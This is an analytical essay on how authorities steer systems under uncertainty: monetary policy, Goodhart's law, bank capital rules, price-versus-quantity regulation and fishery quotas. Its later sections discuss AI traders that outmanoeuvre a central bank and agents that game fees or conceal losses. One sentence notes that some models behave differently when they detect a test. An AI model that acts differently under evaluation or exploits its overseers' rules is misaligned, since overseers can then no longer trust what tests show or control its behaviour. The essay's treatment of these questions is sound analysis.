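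All of these calculations need probabilities, which a bank may not have, particularly if it doubts the form of its model and not just the numbers in it. The Bank of England paper *Caution and gradualism in monetary policy under uncertainty* distinguishes these two kinds of doubt. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted *robust control*, a method from engineering, to cases where probabilities are missing. The bank starts from its preferred model, considers similar models that the available data can't easily rule out, and chooses the policy whose worst result across all of them is least bad. In many simple models of the economy, inflation persists in the worst nearby alternative, so the method recommends a stronger response. If the factor in the last example could be anything from 0.5 to 1.5, a bank guarding against the worst would plan for 1.5 and push by about 1.4.

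Brainard's own example also changes if the bank knows only that the effect lies between 0.5 and 1.5. A push of 1.6 could then miss the target by as much as 1.2, while a push of 2 could miss by at most 1, so the case for the smaller push disappears. But if the effect could be anywhere from −0.5 to 1.5, any push might make things worse, and the safest choice is to do nothing.

Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that when a bank has more than one target and estimates its lever's effects from noisy data, doing nothing gives the best worst-case outcome, because the bank can't rule out that the lever improves one target only by damaging another. They still don't recommend doing nothing. With a single lever, the cautious formula is at most about 10% worse than inaction in the worst case, and it is often far better.

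Brunnermeier applies worst-case reasoning to a central bank that faces AI traders. In his deliberately adverse scenario, the traders' models have learned from every speech and decision the bank has ever made, while the bank can't work out how the traders will react or even put probabilities on their behaviour, so it has to guard against the worst. Brunnermeier concludes that it should adopt blunt rules that are strict and simple, because each extra condition gives a cleverer opponent something else to exploit. He calls this a retreat, since blunt rules penalise good and bad risks alike. His argument supports simple rules better than it supports any particular strength of response. As the examples show, preparing for the worst can mean pushing harder or not pushing at all, depending on which possibilities the bank is willing to dismiss.

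### What a delay does

A push of the right size can still do harm if it responds to old information. Let *x* be the gap between an indicator and its target. Each period the authority removes a fraction *k* of the gap, but it is working from a reading that is *d* periods old:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k x(t−d)

With no delay, *k* = 1 closes the gap in one step. When *k* is between 1 and 2, the gap changes sign at each step but shrinks, and when *k* is above 2, the swings grow. A delay makes the system much easier to destabilise. The last column shows a gap that had been 1 for some time before the authority began to act.

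| Delay *d* | Largest *k* without overshooting | *k* above which swings grow | Gap over time when *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1, 0, 0, 0 … |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1, 0 … |
| 2 | 0.148 | 0.62 | 1, 0, −1, −2, −2, −1, 1, 3, 4 … |

A push that would be perfect without a delay produces an endless cycle when the delay is one period, and swings that keep growing when it is two. The authority keeps pushing down after the gap has closed because it is still responding to the old gap.

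In general, the swings grow once *k* exceeds 2 sin(π/(4*d* + 2)). If the operator of an agent marketplace adjusts a fee every minute to control traffic, but the traffic figures are an hour old, then *d* is 60 and the operator can correct at most 2.6% of the measured gap each minute without making the swings grow. Adjusting the fee more often without getting newer figures would lower that limit further.

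Friedman had reached a related result in 1953 without modelling the delay at all. He split fluctuations in income into those that would have occurred anyway, with standard deviation σ_D, and those that policy adds, with standard deviation σ_P. If the correlation between the two is ρ, the variance of income is

σ_D² + σ_P² + 2ρσ_Dσ_P

Policy therefore reduces fluctuations only if ρ is below −σ_P/(2σ_D). When the policy is as large as the disturbances, the correlation must be below −0.5, so a policy that pushes in the right direction more often than not can still increase fluctuations. At a correlation of −0.4, it increases the variance by 20%. Shrinking the same policy to 40% of its size would reduce the variance by 16%.

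Delay weakens the negative correlation between a policy's effects and the disturbances it is meant to offset. If disturbances follow a smooth four-year cycle, a policy that would cancel them exactly has a correlation of −1 when it takes effect on time and −0.5 when it takes effect eight months late. With an eight-month delay, income is as variable as it would be without the policy, and with a delay between eight and 40 months it is more variable. Friedman concluded that central banks should stop trying to offset each fluctuation and let the money supply grow at a steady rate.

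*Stabilization Policy and Lags* (Cooper and Fischer, 1972) disputed that conclusion. In their model, longer lags made the best response stronger, and only unpredictable variation in the lags made it weaker. If disturbances tended to persist, a sufficiently weak response to the gap always reduced fluctuations compared with steady money growth.

Their model differs from the equation above in three important ways. Part of each policy change works immediately, the gap shrinks somewhat even if nobody acts, and the authority responds to how fast the gap is changing as well as to its size, which lets it ease off before it overshoots. The main question is whether the authority knows the pattern of the lag well enough to do this, and Friedman's range of 6 to 29 months suggests that it may not. But both sides' calculations allow a gentle response.

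### The Great Inflation and its end

US consumer prices rose by little more than 1% a year in the early 1960s and by nearly 15% in the year to March 1980. After Paul Volcker became chair of the Federal Reserve in August 1979, the Fed switched to targeting the money supply, and its interest rate passed 19% in 1981. By the end of 1982 inflation was below 4%.

Unemployment rose from about 6% when Volcker took office to 10.8% at the end of 1982, and did not return to 6% until 1987. If 6% was the normal rate, the excess from 1980 to 1985 comes to about 13 *point-years*, where one point-year is an extra 1% of the workforce out of work for a year. Inflation fell by about ten points over the same period, so each point of reduction took roughly 1.3 point-years of excess unemployment. But nobody can observe the normal rate directly, and if it was 7%, both figures are only about half as large.

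The episode is strong evidence that a central bank can bring inflation down if it accepts a severe recession. Economists still disagree about why the bank had let inflation rise so high. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (Vansteenberghe, 2026) reviews the dispute.

Richard Clarida, Jordi Galí and Mark Gertler argued in 2000 that the Fed had responded too weakly to inflation before 1979. They estimated that it raised its interest rate by 0.83 points for each point of expected inflation in that period, and by 2.15 points afterwards. By the first estimate, a five-point rise in expected inflation would lead to a 4.15-point rise in the rate, so borrowing would become cheaper in real terms. This would violate the Taylor principle, which says the rate should rise by more than inflation does, and inflation could then rise simply because people expected it to.

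Athanasios Orphanides examined the forecasts Fed officials had at the time, rather than the revised figures economists used later. Judged by those forecasts, the Fed responded strongly to inflation both before and after 1979. But officials in the 1970s misjudged the output gap, believing the economy was far below its potential when it wasn't. In Taylor's formula, mistaking an economy on trend for one 6% below trend lowers the interest rate by three percentage points, even if the bank responds to inflation exactly as it should.

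If the response was too weak, the bank should push harder, but if the indicator was wrong, the bank should rely less on it, and a stronger response to it would have made things worse. Later evidence supports Orphanides on at least one point, which is that estimates of the output gap made at the time are later revised by about as much as the gap itself. But Jean Boivin, who also used the original forecasts and allowed for gradual change in the Fed's behaviour, found a weak response to inflation in the later 1970s, so both problems may have been present. Christopher Sims and Tao Zha, by contrast, found that changes in policy were too small to account for the rise and fall of inflation, which leaves a larger role for shocks such as the oil price rises of 1973 and 1979.

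More data may not settle the matter. Sophocles Mavroeidis found that the evidence after 1979 is too weak to establish whether the Fed was following the Taylor principle. He suggests this may be because good policy keeps inflation steady, which leaves little evidence of how the bank would respond to a large rise. John Cochrane's objection is more radical. In the standard modern model, a bank holds inflation in place by threatening to react if it strays. If the threat works, inflation doesn't stray, and the size of the threatened reaction never appears in the data. Vansteenberghe reports that every reply to Cochrane relies on a further assumption to recover the size of that reaction.

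### Whether inflation targeting helped

New Zealand adopted the first formal inflation target in 1990. Under *inflation targeting*, a central bank announces an inflation target and adjusts its interest rate to reach it. Inflation then fell and became steadier in most countries that adopted targets, but also in countries that didn't.

*Does Inflation Targeting Matter?* (2003), by Laurence Ball and Niamh Sheridan, compared seven rich countries that adopted inflation targets in the early 1990s with thirteen that had not. The adopters improved more, but they had also started with worse inflation, and countries with unusually bad inflation tend to move back towards the average whatever they do. Once Ball and Sheridan allowed for the starting point, they found no benefit to inflation, growth or interest rates from targeting.

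Later studies of rich countries mostly agreed. Shu Lin and Haichun Ye matched adopters with similar non-adopters. In 2007 they reported no significant effect in industrial countries, but in 2009 they reported lower and steadier inflation among adopters in developing countries. Carlos Eduardo Gonçalves and João Salles also found benefits in emerging economies. In 2010, Ricardo Brito and Brianne Bystedt reported that the apparent benefits in developing countries weakened once they allowed for worldwide trends, and that growth was lower while countries were adopting targets.

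Targets may have done more to steady expectations. Vansteenberghe describes a study in which Refet Gürkaynak, Andrew Levin and Eric Swanson looked at how much investors' long-run inflation expectations moved when economic news arrived. Expectations moved less in Sweden, and in Britain after 1997, than in the United States, which had no official numerical target until 2012. But other researchers found no such effect in Japan after it announced a target.

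Ball and Sheridan compared countries that announced an inflation target and organised policy around it with thirteen countries that had no target. For rich countries in the 1990s, the value of having a target was probably small. But many of the thirteen were also raising interest rates when inflation rose, so the comparison doesn't show that steering by feedback fails.

### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

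In August 2020, after a decade in which inflation had mostly been too low, the Fed announced that it would probably aim for inflation "moderately above 2 percent for some time" to make up the shortfall. Prices began to rise quickly the following spring. The Fed judged that the rise would be temporary and left its rate near zero until March 2022, when inflation was above 8%. The European Central Bank waited until July to raise its rates.

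The main uncertainty in 2021 was therefore about persistence, and Söderström's result supports a stronger response to that kind of uncertainty. Simple rules based on recent core or domestic inflation also implied that the ECB should raise rates in 2021, as Balint Tatar and Volker Wieland found in work that Vansteenberghe cites. Waiting may also do harm that standard models leave out. *The Inflation Attention Threshold and Inflation Surges* (2023) models people who start paying close attention to inflation only once it is high, and inflation then becomes more volatile. In simulations, simple Taylor rules did considerably worse than rules that held inflation down more firmly, especially if the bank also smoothed its rate changes.

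Later events were less favourable to the rules. With inflation at 6% and output on trend, roughly the US position at the end of 2021, Taylor's formula gives a rate of 10%. The Fed never raised its rate above 5.5%. Inflation still fell, unemployment stayed below 4% throughout the rate rises, and there was no recession like Volcker's.

Besides the recovery of supply chains, one possible reason is that people still expected inflation to return to 2%, so a smaller push was enough. Another is that the Phillips curve becomes steep when there are more vacancies than unemployed workers, so inflation can fall a long way while unemployment barely rises. Vansteenberghe reports that researchers have found the evidence for this steepening fragile. All of these explanations may have played a part.

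Both central banks have since changed their strategies. In August 2025 the Fed dropped its plan to make up for low inflation by aiming above 2%. Jerome Powell, its chair at the time, said the idea of a deliberate, moderate overshoot had proved irrelevant. The Fed did not reconsider the 2% goal in its strategy review, and reaffirmed it in January 2026. In its 2021 strategy, the ECB promised "especially forceful or persistent" action to stop inflation settling below target when interest rates were near their lower limit. In 2025 it changed this to appropriately forceful or persistent action against large, sustained misses in either direction.

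The Fed and the ECB have corrected a bias towards worrying about low inflation, but neither has put a number on how strongly it will respond. Vansteenberghe notes that no study had established what the public took "moderately above 2 percent for some time" to mean before the Fed withdrew the phrase. The ECB has not specified how large or sustained a miss must be to prompt a strong response. The next time inflation rises and a bank decides to wait, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the bank is following its strategy.

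## When those being steered adapt to the lever

In Brainard's model, the central bank doesn't know exactly how strongly its interest rate affects inflation, but using the rate doesn't change the strength of the effect. In a real economy it can, because people notice what an authority is doing and plan around it. Two ideas from the 1970s describe how this undermines the statistics the authority relies on.

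### The Lucas critique

In the 1970s, economists compared policies by running them through large statistical models. Simplified, such a model has the form

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, e(t))

where *y* describes the economy, *x* the policy settings and *e* random shocks. θ is a set of numbers that economists estimate from past data, such as the share of extra income that households spend. To compare two policies, they changed *x* and kept θ the same.

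In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the American economist Robert Lucas objected that θ sums up people's decisions, which depend on what they expect the authority to do. If the authority chooses *x* by a rule λ, then θ is really θ(λ), and changing the rule changes θ. Lucas concluded that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models", an argument known as the *Lucas critique*.

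One of his examples is the Phillips curve. In his version, firms produce more than usual only when prices rise faster than people expected:

output gap = s × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose *s* is 0.5, and inflation has varied around 2% for so long that everyone expects 2%. In years when it reaches 4%, output is 1% above trend. An economist who plots these years sees a stable trade-off and might advise holding inflation at 4% to gain 1% of output every year. But once people expect 4%, the gain is 0.5 × (4 − 4) = 0, so output returns to trend while inflation stays at 4%.

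The slope *s* can change too. A firm that sees its own price rise has to guess whether its product has become more valuable or all prices are going up. In Lucas's model, *s* is proportional to τ²/(τ² + σ²), where τ² is the variance of relative prices and σ² the variance of unexpected changes in the general price level. With τ² = 4 and σ² = 1, the fraction is 0.8. If erratic policy raises σ² to 4, the fraction falls to 0.5 and *s* falls in proportion, from 0.5 to about 0.31, so even a surprise has less effect.

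Lucas's critique applies to predicting the results of a policy that people haven't yet lived under. He accepted that the models' short-term forecasts were good, since forecasters kept re-estimating the parameters θ as they drifted. Predictions about a new policy sometimes fail immediately. If a government announces a temporary income tax surcharge, people pay much of it out of savings, so spending falls by less than the usual relation between income and spending implies.

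Lucas's remedy was to model the aims and constraints behind people's decisions, which should stay the same when policy changes. He also wanted authorities to follow announced rules. An outsider can predict people's responses only if they and the outsider have similar expectations of what the authority will do, so policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence".

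### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, made a similar point at a 1975 conference in Sydney: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once an authority puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that he meant it as a throwaway line and had only limited evidence for it.

The two ideas overlap, but Lucas derived his from a theory of how people decide, and it doesn't imply that the relation collapses. The relation can change predictably, and the change can even strengthen the lever. Lucas calculated that an investment tax credit might have several times the effect that a standard estimate implied, because firms that expect the credit to come and go will hurry to invest while it lasts.

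Goodhart's law covers more kinds of failure than the Lucas critique. Officials who have set a target want to show that they hit it, so they may change their own behaviour or overlook manipulation by others. Some failures don't require anyone to adapt. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, include cases in which the indicator never caused the target, as when somebody cools a thermometer to treat a fever. They separate these from cases in which people manipulate the indicator, which are closest to the Lucas critique. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the law concerns genuine regularities that depend on the institutions of their time.

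### Money-supply targets around 1980

Goodhart was thinking of money-supply targets. Total spending equals the stock of money multiplied by its *velocity*, the number of times a year the average pound or dollar changes hands. If velocity reliably grows by 3% a year and a central bank wants spending to grow by 7%, it should let money grow by about 4%. In the early 1970s, central banks tended to target whichever measure of money had tracked spending most closely. By 1975 many of the relations between money and spending had broken down, and Goodhart noticed that those for the targeted measures seemed to have broken down the most.

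Britain tried again in March 1980, when Margaret Thatcher's government set targets for sterling M3, which counted cash and the sterling deposits of British residents in banks. It planned to bring annual growth down from 7–11% to 4–8% over four years. The Bank of England already penalised banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast, under a control nicknamed the *corset*, but banks had found a way around it. Instead of taking a saver's deposit and lending it to a company, a bank would guarantee the company's IOU, and the saver would buy it. The company still got its loan and the saver still earned interest, but no deposit appeared in sterling M3.

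When the authorities removed the corset in June 1980, this business returned to the banks' books, and sterling M3 rose by about 5% in July alone. It far overshot its target range that year, yet inflation fell from more than 20% in spring 1980 to about 5% in 1983. Savers were keeping more money in deposits that paid high interest, so growth in sterling M3 no longer meant growth in spending. The government suspended the target in October 1985 and dropped it in 1987.

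In the United States, the Federal Reserve's main target from October 1979 was M1, which consisted mostly of cash and checking accounts. Most checking accounts paid no interest, so as interest rates rose, savers moved money into money market funds, which paid market rates and often let customers write checks. These funds grew from about $10 billion at the end of 1978 to more than $200 billion four years later. From January 1981, Congress let banks across the country offer checking accounts that paid interest. People moved savings they had no plans to spend into these accounts, which counted as part of M1.

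In 1982 M1 grew by more than 8%, against a target of 2.5–5.5%, while total spending grew by only about 4%. Forcing M1 back into its range would have deepened a severe recession. The Fed stopped steering by M1 that autumn and set no target for it after 1986. Canada also gave up its M1 target in 1982.

The American case isn't a clean test of Goodhart's law. Congress had changed what a checking account was, and lower inflation and interest rates made people more willing to hold money. The corset is better evidence, because banks used the guarantees specifically to escape it. Inflation did come down in both countries, so high interest rates still worked as a lever while the indicator was failing.

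### Risk weights and leverage ratios

Bank regulators have had similar trouble with rules on *capital*, the part of a bank's funding that comes from shareholders, who bear losses before depositors do. A *leverage ratio* is capital divided by total assets. The Basel accords, international standards for bank regulation, instead multiply each asset by a *risk weight* before adding them up. The first accord, in 1988, counted business loans in full and mortgages at half their value, and required capital equal to 8% of the weighted total. A bank therefore needed €8 billion of capital to hold €100 billion of business loans, but only €4 billion for €100 billion of mortgages.

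Risk-weighted capital requirements gave banks a reason to choose assets whose weights understated their risks. In *Comments on The Dog and the Frisbee*, José De Gregorio (2012) describes how banks borrowed to expand mortgage lending before the 2008 financial crisis, which increased their leverage more than their risk-weighted assets.

The second Basel accord, agreed in 2004, let banks estimate the risk of each loan with their own models if a supervisor approved them. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, tested those estimates in Germany. Supervisors there approved the models one group of loans at a time, so for a while a firm could have loans from two banks when only one bank's estimate affected its capital requirement. Both banks estimated the firm's chance of defaulting within a year, but the estimates that affected capital requirements were 22 to 29%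 lower.

Interest rates on those loans were similar or higher, which suggests that the banks knew the real risk. Using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for all the modelled loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. The underestimates were worst for loans made after the reform, and the banks didn't simply lower their estimate for an existing loan when the new rule began to apply to it. Behn and colleagues therefore conclude that the rule changed the banks' incentives and that this made the models less accurate.

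In *The dog and the frisbee* (2012), the Bank of England economists Haldane and Madouros asked whether a simple rule would have given better warning of the financial crisis. They looked at about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. During the crisis, 37 of them failed or needed government intervention. Before the crisis, the risk-weighted capital ratios of these 37 hadn't differed significantly from those of the survivors, but their leverage ratios had been lower by a statistically significant 1.2 percentage points on average.

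Haldane and Madouros blame complexity. The first Basel accord ran to 30 pages and the second to 347. A large bank's models may contain millions of parameters, which the bank has to estimate from at most a few decades of data. The models can therefore fit accidents of the past rather than lasting patterns.

De Gregorio argues instead that leverage predicted failure well because regulators weren't limiting it. Banks make sure to meet whatever limit applies to them, so the regulated ratio is less useful for telling which ones are in danger. He argues that the risk-weighted ratio would have been the better predictor if regulators had limited leverage instead.

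Haldane and Madouros's second sample supports this. Among 8,500 mostly small American banks, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure but the leverage ratio didn't. These banks were already subject to a leverage limit, which may have encouraged them to hold riskier assets. Haldane and Madouros also consider another explanation, that complex measures work better for simple banks, but a further test on this sample counts against it. They tried to predict failures with a model that combined five indicators. With data on only 100 banks, the model did worse than assuming that every bank was equally likely to fail. Even with data on 1,000 banks, it did worse than a single measure of liquidity. This makes De Gregorio's explanation more likely.

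Both sides recommend using the two ratios together, so that a bank that games one may still be constrained by the other. Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2021), in *Taking uncertainty seriously*, also recommend simple methods as a complement to complex ones. They find that simple methods can do better when data are scarce or extreme losses are common. Regulators moved some way in this direction by adding a leverage ratio in the third Basel accord. Trapanese, in *Regulatory complexity, uncertainty and systemic risk*, describes the accord's final version as a step towards simplicity.

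De Gregorio also recommends watching indicators that no rule limits. For example, the operator of an agent marketplace that charges per message could also watch the total volume of data. Agents that pack 40 requests into one message to save on fees have no reason to hide the message's length until the operator starts charging for length too.

### Asymmetric understanding

The banks that exploited these rules were run by people whose motives the regulators at least understood. In a paper presented at the Jackson Hole conference of central bankers in August 2026, Brunnermeier considers what happens when that is no longer true. He calls understanding *asymmetric* when one party can correctly predict how the other will respond, even in new circumstances, while the other keeps predicting the first party's behavior wrongly, even with its best model.

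His example is the second game between the AI system AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Professional commentators at first thought AlphaGo's 37th move was a mistake, but it helped win the game. Once they had worked out its logic, the asymmetry on that point disappeared.

A system can be hard to explain without adapting to the people steering it. Doctors used aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it works, and this did little harm because its effects were stable. AI traders, however, can study a central bank's record and plan around it. Brunnermeier worries that they could trap the bank by borrowing so heavily that a rate rise would set off a financial crisis. The bank may then have to leave rates low, and it might recognise the trap only afterwards.

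He presents this as an adverse case to prepare for, not a forecast, and expects the benefits of AI in finance to outweigh the dangers. Ann Saphir of Reuters reported that central bankers at the conference were more concerned with nearer problems, though Susan Collins, president of the Boston Fed, said that papers framing such stark alternatives could help the discussion.

Brunnermeier argues that the Lucas critique poses two problems in this scenario. First, relations estimated from past data become less reliable, because AI agents adjust to an announced policy more quickly and completely than people would. Second, Lucas's remedy stops working, because economists can't model the lasting aims behind an agent's decisions if nobody can read those aims in its network. The agent's behaviour may also change with its instructions, with retraining or with the oversight it expects.

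Economists could still test a proposed rule on AI agents and record what the agents do, which they can't do with a whole country of people. But Brunnermeier points out that some models behave differently when they detect a test, and results for one version of a model may not hold for the next.

### The case for blunt rules

Brunnermeier's case for blunt rules rests on three premises about agents that understand the authority better than it understands them:

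1. Every refinement of a rule gives them something else to exploit.
2. Leaving decisions to officials' discretion doesn't help, because the agents will learn any hidden pattern in them.
3. Only genuine randomness within announced bounds stays unpredictable.

He supports the preference for simple rules with a 2015 result by the economist Gabriel Carroll. In Carroll's model, an employer knows some of the actions a worker could take, suspects there are others, and wants the highest profit guaranteed whatever those others are. The best contract pays the worker a fixed share of output.

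Suppose the known method takes 25 in effort from the worker and produces either 80 or 120, with equal odds. The employer could offer half of the output, or a bonus of 50 whenever output reaches 80. Either way, the worker receives 50 on average and is left with 25 after effort, and the employer keeps 50. The worker then discovers an effortless method that produces 80 55% of the time and otherwise nothing. With the bonus, the new method earns the worker 27.5 on average, so the worker switches and the employer's average profit drops to 16.5. With the half share, the new method would earn the worker only 22, so the worker doesn't switch.

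The half share also protects the employer against methods that neither the employer nor the worker has thought of yet. The worker will switch only to a method that pays the worker at least 25 on average, and the employer receives the same amount.

Carroll's result doesn't transfer easily to a central bank. In his model, the employer can measure output and share it with a worker who wants money. A regulator trying to prevent crises has no such output to share, and it can't be sure what AI agents are optimising. The result illustrates why a sharp cutoff can be dangerous, but it doesn't show that simple rules are best in general.

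### How well the premises hold up

In *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*, the economist Raghuram Rajan questions whether the asymmetry would arise. Authorities will have AI too, so both sides of the contest may be people with AI. Human behavior is also hard to explain, and people often have the wrong incentives, but regulators already deal with these problems through capital requirements, collateral and supervision. Rajan adds that different AI models may behave differently enough to make coordination harder. He asked three models to rewrite "Mary Had a Little Lamb" and got three different poems, which is slight evidence for this claim.

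Brunnermeier expects the market to keep its advantage even if the central bank uses AI. He would like supervisors to have a more capable model than any that companies release. That would help, but it would make them depend on the firms that build such models. Unlike traders, a central bank also has to explain its decisions to the public. So Rajan is right that the gap could be much smaller than Brunnermeier fears, but better tools alone may not close it.

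The evidence from German banks fits the premise about refinements, but suggests a narrower version. The refined rule depended on numbers the banks supplied themselves, and Behn and colleagues found that capital requirements tracked actual losses less well where banks had more discretion over the inputs. A refinement based on facts that banks can't easily alter might be much safer. The evidence also counts against an alternative Brunnermeier mentions, having supervisors vet the AI models that traders use. He bases this on the second Basel accord's system for approving banks' models, which failed to prevent the underestimates in Germany.

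Simple rules also burden harmless conduct. In American Banker's *Setting the record straight on why leverage ratio must change*, the Clearing House, a bank trade group, complains that a leverage ratio treats deposits at the central bank as if they were as risky as leveraged loans. The group has an interest in looser rules, but its complaint is partly justified. Suppose shareholders require a return of 10% a year and depositors require 3%. Funding an asset under a 4% leverage ratio then costs 0.28 percentage points a year more than funding it entirely from deposits. This makes a safe asset with a margin of 0.2 points unprofitable but hardly affects a risky loan with a margin of 3 points, so a flat rule can push banks towards risk.

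Activity can also move outside the rule's boundary, as it did when British banks replaced deposits with guarantees. De Gregorio expects that if regulators limit both capital ratios, fragility may appear in banks' off-balance-sheet commitments. A simple rule has fewer boundaries than a complex one, but a great deal of activity can move out of the authority's sight by crossing just one of them.

The premise about discretion is plausible for routine decisions. Brunnermeier cites a simulation of the Fed's rate-setting committee, built from language models, that could help traders predict the committee's choices. Financial crises are rarer and differ more from one another, so they offer less to learn from. But traders may not need AI to see that authorities tend to intervene in the banks' favour, as Brunnermeier notes they did in 2008 and when Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023. *Constructive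 ambiguity*, the practice of staying vague about future rescues so that banks take fewer risks, was already becoming less effective.

Brunnermeier also sees a case for more opacity, because a predictable central bank is easier to exploit. This conflicts with Lucas's advice that authorities take citizens into their confidence. Announced randomness is a possible compromise, since people know the odds but can't predict the outcome. Suppose a supervisor audits 5% of trades at random, and an agent can gain $1,000 by concealing a loss but must pay $30,000 if caught. The expected penalty is $1,500, so concealment is unprofitable on average even if the agent knows the rule. If the audits followed a learnable pattern, the agent would conceal losses in the other 95% of trades. Similarly, American regulators began requesting bank reports on surprise dates in 1869 so that banks couldn't tidy their accounts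 in advance.

Even with randomness, the settings still have to be right. If concealment gains the agent $2,000, it becomes profitable again, and a capable agent will work that out. Randomising an interest rate would be harder to justify than randomising audits, because it would make borrowing costs less predictable for households as well as traders. By Ashby's result, a random response also does nothing to cancel a disturbance.

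## Setting a price, an amount or a share

An authority that wants less of something can charge for it or limit it. For example, the operator of an agent marketplace could set a fee per message or cap messages per hour. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) gives a formula for choosing between the two.

### When a price beats a limit

Suppose a regulator wants a factory to clean up its emissions. Each further tonne costs the factory more to remove than the last, and removing it benefits the neighbours slightly less. The best amount to remove is where the cost of removing one more tonne (the *marginal cost*) equals its benefit (the *marginal benefit*). A regulator who knows both can order that amount or charge the matching price for each tonne the factory still emits, and the result is the same. The choice between setting an amount and setting a price matters only when the regulator is unsure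 of the costs.

Suppose the marginal benefit is 40 − *q* dollars when the factory removes *q* tonnes, and the regulator expects a marginal cost of 10 + 2*q*. These are equal at 10 tonnes, where both are $30. The actual marginal cost is equally likely to be $6 higher or $6 lower than expected. If it is higher, the best amount falls to 8 tonnes. The factory still removes 10 tonnes if ordered to, but only 7 if it faces a $30 charge, so the charge comes closer. If the marginal benefit falls more steeply, as 70 − 4*q*, the best amount at the higher cost is 9 tonnes, and the order comes closer.

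| Marginal benefit falls by | Best amount if costs are high | Amount under the order | Amount under the charge | Average loss, order | Average loss, charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 a tonne | 8 | 10 | 7 | $6 | $1.50 |
| $4 a tonne | 9 | 10 | 7 | $3 | $12 |

Weitzman's formula gives the expected advantage of the price:

Δ = σ²(C″ + B″) / 2C″²

σ² is the variance of the marginal cost, here 36. C″ is how steeply marginal cost rises, here 2, and B″ is the slope of marginal benefit, here −1 or −4. The formula gives $4.50 in the first case and −$9 in the second, which match the table. A price does better when marginal costs rise more steeply than marginal benefits fall.

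A limit works better when harm rises sharply beyond a certain amount, because B″ is then a large negative number. Weitzman gives the example of the pollution level at which a river becomes unfit for swimming. Unless costs and benefits tend to move together, uncertainty about the benefits drops out of the formula because it hurts both methods equally.

A price is also risky when marginal costs are nearly flat, because a small mistake in the price produces a huge change in the amount. Software agents may often respond to prices this way. If the next message is worth two cents to every agent, a fee of 1.9 cents stops none of them and a fee of 2.1 cents stops them all.

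Setting a price works better when there are many producers whose costs vary independently, because errors average out and the producers with low costs do more of the work. If 100 such factories replace the single one in the steep case, the price goes from being $9 worse than individual orders to $8.82 better. But if the correlation between their costs is above about one half, individual orders are better again. A hundred agents running on the same model could behave much like one large factory.

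*Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) extends the rule to several jurisdictions whose pollution crosses borders. If their uncertainties are independent, each can choose between a price and an amount by comparing its own two slopes. Both the rule and this extension assume that an authority has to keep its setting for a while. If it could adjust the setting continually and everyone responded at once, the choice would hardly matter.

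### A fixed catch and a share of the stock

The form of a limit can matter as much as its size. Suppose a fish stock of *N* tonnes grows each year by

0.4*N*(1 − *N*/1,000)

The growth rate is 0.4, and the habitat can hold at most 1,000 tonnes. Growth peaks at 100 tonnes a year, when the stock is 500 tonnes, so the stock can sustain a fixed catch of at most 100 tonnes a year.

Now a bad winter cuts the stock to 450 tonnes. It grows by 0.4 × 450 × 0.55 = 99 tonnes, one less than the catch, so the next year starts at 449 and growth is slightly lower again. The decline is easy to miss at first, with about 400 tonnes left after 25 years, but the shortfall keeps widening, and the fish run out in the 48th year.

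If the manager had instead let crews take 20% of the stock, they would also have caught 100 tonnes in a normal year. After the bad winter they would have caught 90 tonnes, the stock would have grown to 459 tonnes, and within ten years it would have recovered to about 494.

Setting a share is also safer when the manager misjudges the stock. If the estimate is always 30% too high, crews take 26% of the real stock each year, and the stock settles at 350 tonnes. They would have to take 40% every year to wipe it out. But the manager needs a new estimate each year, and a share protects the stock less if the estimates stay high while the stock falls, as they did for the northern cod off Newfoundland.

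A tax on landed fish can protect a stock without an annual estimate of its size. As fish become scarce, each tonne costs more to catch, so crews who also pay the tax stop fishing while some fish remain. Jensen and Vestergaard (2003) report that Weitzman, in later work, preferred such taxes to tradable quotas when nobody can predict how many young fish will join the stock.

A limit on AI agents could be a fixed amount or a share of capacity. Suppose a shared database can handle 1,000 requests a second and its operator allows agents 200 of them. If a fault halves the capacity, a fixed limit lets agents use 40% of what is left, while a 20% limit automatically cuts them to 100 requests a second.

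### Tradable catch shares

A limit on a whole fleet gives each crew a reason to race the others for the fish, and then to lobby for a higher limit. Under *catch shares*, the manager still sets the total each year, but each holder owns a fixed percentage of it. The most studied kind is the *individual transferable quota*, which holders can sell. A share is worth more when the fish stock is healthy, so its owner gains from restraint.

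In *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008) compared 11,135 fisheries from 1950 to 2003, 121 of which had adopted such quotas. They counted a fishery as collapsed if its catch fell below 10% of its previous record. By 2003, about 27% of the world's fisheries had collapsed by this measure, and the rate among those with quotas was about half that of the rest.

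Managers may have introduced quotas mostly where fisheries were already doing well. Many of the 121 fisheries with quotas were in Alaska, Iceland, New Zealand and Australia. Costello and colleagues therefore matched them with similar fisheries in the same ecosystem or of the same species, and also compared fisheries with their own past. In the matched comparisons, fisheries with quotas had a collapse rate about seven percentage points lower, and each additional year under quotas roughly offset the yearly rise in collapses among fisheries without them.

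In *Tragedy, property rights, and the commons*, Isaksen and Richter (2019) used two other methods to deal with selection and still found that property rights reduced the risk of collapse. The effect was stronger where owners could sell their rights, where the law protected ownership well and where the species reproduced quickly. Catch shares therefore probably help, though how much is less certain. Catches are a poor measure of how many fish are in the sea, and part of the gain may come from better catch reporting, which governments often introduced along with quotas.

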